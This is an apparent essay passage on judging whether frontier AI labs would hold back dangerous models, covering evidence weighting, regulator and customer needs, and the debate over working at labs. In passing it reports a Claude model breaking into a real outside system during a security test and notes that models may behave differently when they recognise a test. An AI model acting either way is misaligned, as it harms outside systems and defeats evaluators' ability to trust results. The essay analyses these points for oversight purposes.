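Bad acts also come in groups. An observer who treats the departures of Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike and the closure of their team as three independent failures will judge OpenAI much too harshly. Using a scorecard grade alongside the conduct behind it also double-counts evidence, because the reviewers have already taken the lab's framework into account.

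### Counting incentives twice

Incentives can properly affect both the starting estimate and the ratios, because the two measure different things. The starting estimate is how likely a lab in this position is to hold back a model. Each ratio compares two labs in that position, one that would hold back a model and one that wouldn't.

It is a mistake to start lab A at 20% because it needs investors, and then lower the ratio for its dropped promise from 0.4 to 0.3 because investors must have wanted the change. A would end at 20% instead of 25%. Investor pressure is a reason to raise the ratio, because if it leads even careful labs to drop such promises, dropping one reveals less about the lab. With a ratio of 0.5, A would end at 29%.

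Double counting is harder to notice with the labs' pause commitments. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all weakened theirs, so it is reasonable to give a new lab a low starting estimate. But an observer who gives Anthropic a low starting estimate for the same reason, and then counts its dropped promise as conduct, has used one event twice. Anthropic's starting estimate should depend on what the other three labs did.

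### Choosing which acts to include

An observer who left out lab A's dropped promise would put the lab at 45%, while one who left out its refused contract would put it at 10%, even if both used the correct ratios. This is why Nathan Calvin and Dario Amodei could both write accurate lists about Anthropic and reach opposite conclusions.

The best protection is to write down a rule for choosing acts before looking for them. For example, an observer might include every decision from the past two years in which a lab's published promises or its safety staff's advice conflicted with moving faster or earning more revenue. Calvin's and Amodei's examples would both have to meet that rule.

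The rule should also fit the hypothesis. In *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike* (2026), the journalist Nihal Krishan contrasts Anthropic's first place in the AI Safety Index with reports linking its technology to a strike on a school in Minab, Iran, that killed around 120 girls. Amodei said he didn't know how the system had been used, but that even such a use would not violate the company's red lines because a human kept the final decision. This is highly relevant to whether Anthropic controls what customers do with its models. It is much less relevant to whether the company would hold back a dangerous model, since a careful lab and a careless lab could both lose track of how a military customer uses their models. The same test applies to Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms, and an observer shouldn't count military decisions only when they make the lab look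 good.

Acts that the lab didn't choose should get a ratio of about 1. Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026) report in *AISN #77* that OpenAI limited its first preview of GPT-5.6 to trusted partners at the US government's request. From outside, this looked much like Anthropic's limited release of Mythos in April, which was voluntary. But by 12 June the government had blocked Anthropic from releasing Mythos to foreigners, and it lifted the ban on 30 June, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. An observer can credit Anthropic for limiting the release in April, but not for withholding the model from foreigners during the ban.

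Luck can also distort a lab's record. Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team in late August 2026 to join the research group METR. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) writes that it was partly luck that Anthropic had not had an incident as severe as the Hugging Face attack. A clean record over a year or two is therefore only mild evidence that a lab is careful.

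### What a regulator needs to know

A regulator writes rules for every lab, and those rules may outlast the leaders who built a lab's reputation. The regulator should therefore give more weight to incentives than most other observers do, and might use the square root or an even lower power.

A regulator also needs to worry more about the least careful lab than the average one, and it can't rely on the best lab's good conduct to restrain the others. Suppose each of six labs had a 90% chance of holding back a dangerous model, which is far better than A or B. If the labs decided independently, the chance that all six would hold back is 0.9⁶, or 53%. At 25% each, it is about one in 4,000. Real labs face the same competition, so their decisions would tend to match. That raises the chance that all six hold back above these figures, but it also raises the chance that none does.

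Conduct is still useful for deciding which labs to inspect first, and a regulator can demand better evidence of it than the public gets. Rai (2026), in *Another Anthropic researcher warns of AI race risks after quitting*, lists what Benton wants from the labs: disclosure of their progress towards self-improving AI, reports of incidents and near misses, minimum safety standards, and independent confirmation that the labs meet those standards. An outside inspection is harder to fake than a policy document, so the ratios would be further from 1.

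A regulator who collects incident reports should also require every lab to search equally hard for incidents. In September, Anthropic said it had found a fourth case in which a Claude model broke into a real outside system during a security test. The case dated from January, and the company then expanded its search to about 481 million transcripts. A lab that searched only a thousand transcripts would probably report fewer incidents and look safer.

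### What a customer needs to know

A company that wants an AI model to answer its customers' questions has the narrower concern of whether the model will do so safely. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* warns that the Index does not certify how safely individual models perform in use, and is better for comparing how vendors govern themselves than for ranking products.

Here the lab's incentives are mostly reassuring, because it loses business when its models harm its customers. The customer can also give past results nearly full weight, since next year's stakes will probably resemble last year's. But the customer's own tests are better evidence than either. If 300 typical tasks produce no serious error, the customer can be about 95% confident that the true rate of serious errors on such tasks is below 1%. A model may behave differently when it recognises a test, so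 the tasks should look like real work.

A customer does need to ask whether the supply could stop. For most businesses, a lab that pauses training is no threat, because it can keep selling its existing models. A defence contractor has more reason to worry about Anthropic, because the refusal that makes the company look more principled to a regulator also led the Pentagon to stop contractors from using Claude in their military work. The refusal is an example of one signal meaning different things to different audiences, which Rosenstock asks about.

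### Whether to work at a frontier lab

Job seekers need to know how a lab will behave, what they would change by working there, and whether the lab should exist. People who agree that AI is dangerous disagree about the last two questions.

Yoshua Bengio, a University of Montreal professor whose research helped make modern AI possible, addressed employees of frontier AI companies in an open letter on 8 October 2026, *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (Bengio, 2026). He grants that there are real reasons to stay, above all that employees have far more information and resources than the public. But he thinks safety work inside the labs isn't slowing the race enough, partly because it sometimes conflicts with the goal of making the next model easier to ship. He also rejects each American company's claim that it must win because only it will use the technology morally, since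 he thinks none of them is prepared to build AI safely.

This is largely an argument from incentives. Bengio accepts that shareholders, profits and the race constrain the chief executives, and he doesn't try to say which lab is best. He applies the argument to safety researchers too, saying in CBS News' *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says* that even they contribute to the danger in some ways. He is also openly recruiting for LawZero, a nonprofit he founded that is trying to build safer AI and, according to the letter, needs more people.

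The blogger Scott Alexander made the opposite case that autumn in an essay called "Against SURA". He uses SURA, short for "stop unilaterally, raise awareness", to mean the view that a careful lab should stop even if others keep racing, and that its employees should quit regardless of their role or how the lab compares with its rivals.

Alexander would prefer a global pause, which he calls Plan A. He thinks it probably won't happen, so people also need a Plan C. Under Plan C, labs that take alignment seriously build a lead. When AI is about to become extremely dangerous, they pause together and concentrate on making one system safe, then release it just before less careful labs catch up. If everyone who worries about safety has left, either the leading labs will do this badly or careless labs will be in the lead.

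Alexander's plan relies on conduct, because it works only if some labs would use their lead for safety. Anthropic's decision to hold back Mythos while the company was ahead is some evidence that they would. But Plan C asks a lab to stop developing AI when the reward for continuing is greatest, and no lab has done anything close to that. Alexander thinks a really good version of the plan has a better than 90% chance of working, while Oliver Habryka of LessWrong thinks it is wild to expect anyone to solve alignment with a lead of six to twelve months.

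Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, objects to Plan C on moral grounds. In *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026), he argues that it amounts to the same thing as openly nationalist calls to win the race. In both cases, people conclude that they should build AI first because it is dangerous and they are the good side. Buterin would rather people act in ways that would make the world better if everyone did the same, and if every lab followed Plan C, the result would just be a race. This is a strong objection to a lab that trusts its own good intentions. It is weaker against an outsider who has good evidence that one lab is much more careful than the rest, though results like 25% for both A and B don't provide such evidence.

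Labs also have options between racing and stopping for good. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, accuses Alexander of attacking a weak version of the idea. In Irving's version, a lab announces that it has stopped capabilities research, moves the staff to alignment and products, and resumes if nobody follows. The lab would keep its worried employees, which removes much of Alexander's objection. Irving also disputes that a promise to pause if rivals do is always easier to get than a unilateral pause. Keeping such a promise requires a lab to act on ambiguous evidence about its rivals, which companies tend not to do.

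For an individual, the dispute depends heavily on how much a resignation raises the chance of a joint pause and how much the person would reduce the danger by staying if no pause happened. Suppose a joint pause has a 10% chance and would cut the risk of catastrophe by 20 percentage points. Suppose also that one safety researcher who stays would cut the risk by 0.01 points if there is no pause. Staying then cuts the expected risk by 0.9 × 0.01, or 0.009 points. Resigning cuts it more if it raises the chance of a pause by more than about 1 in 2,200. A well-known researcher who explains the decision publicly might manage that, but a junior one who leaves quietly almost certainly wouldn't.

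These invented numbers leave out the harm of helping a lab go faster. A safety researcher may cause little of that harm, but speeding up the lab is the whole job of someone who makes its models more capable. Alexander's argument is therefore much stronger for safety jobs than for capabilities jobs.

Assessing the lab helps a safety researcher estimate how much good they can do by staying. If a lab has a 25% chance of holding back a model when its own process requires it, most warnings won't stop a release, although the researcher might still make the model safer before it goes out. An applicant can ask what happened after the last serious warning, who had the power to overrule it, and whether the person who raised it still works there. Someone who doesn't like the answers can do similar work elsewhere, as Benton chose to do.

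Applicants who turn down a lab can tell it why, as Amodei asks Anthropic's recruits to do. thezvi worries that some candidates cite a practice as their reason only to show that they would fit in at Anthropic, which would mislead other labs about what attracts staff.

People who accept a job at a lab also have their own incentives. Anthropic's share listing has made many of its employees millionaires, according to CBS News. Bengio admits that he spent years believing what he needed to believe to keep doing work he loved, even though he was a university professor with no lab stock to protect. Before the first shares arrive, a new employee could list the events that would justify leaving and give the list to a friend outside the company.
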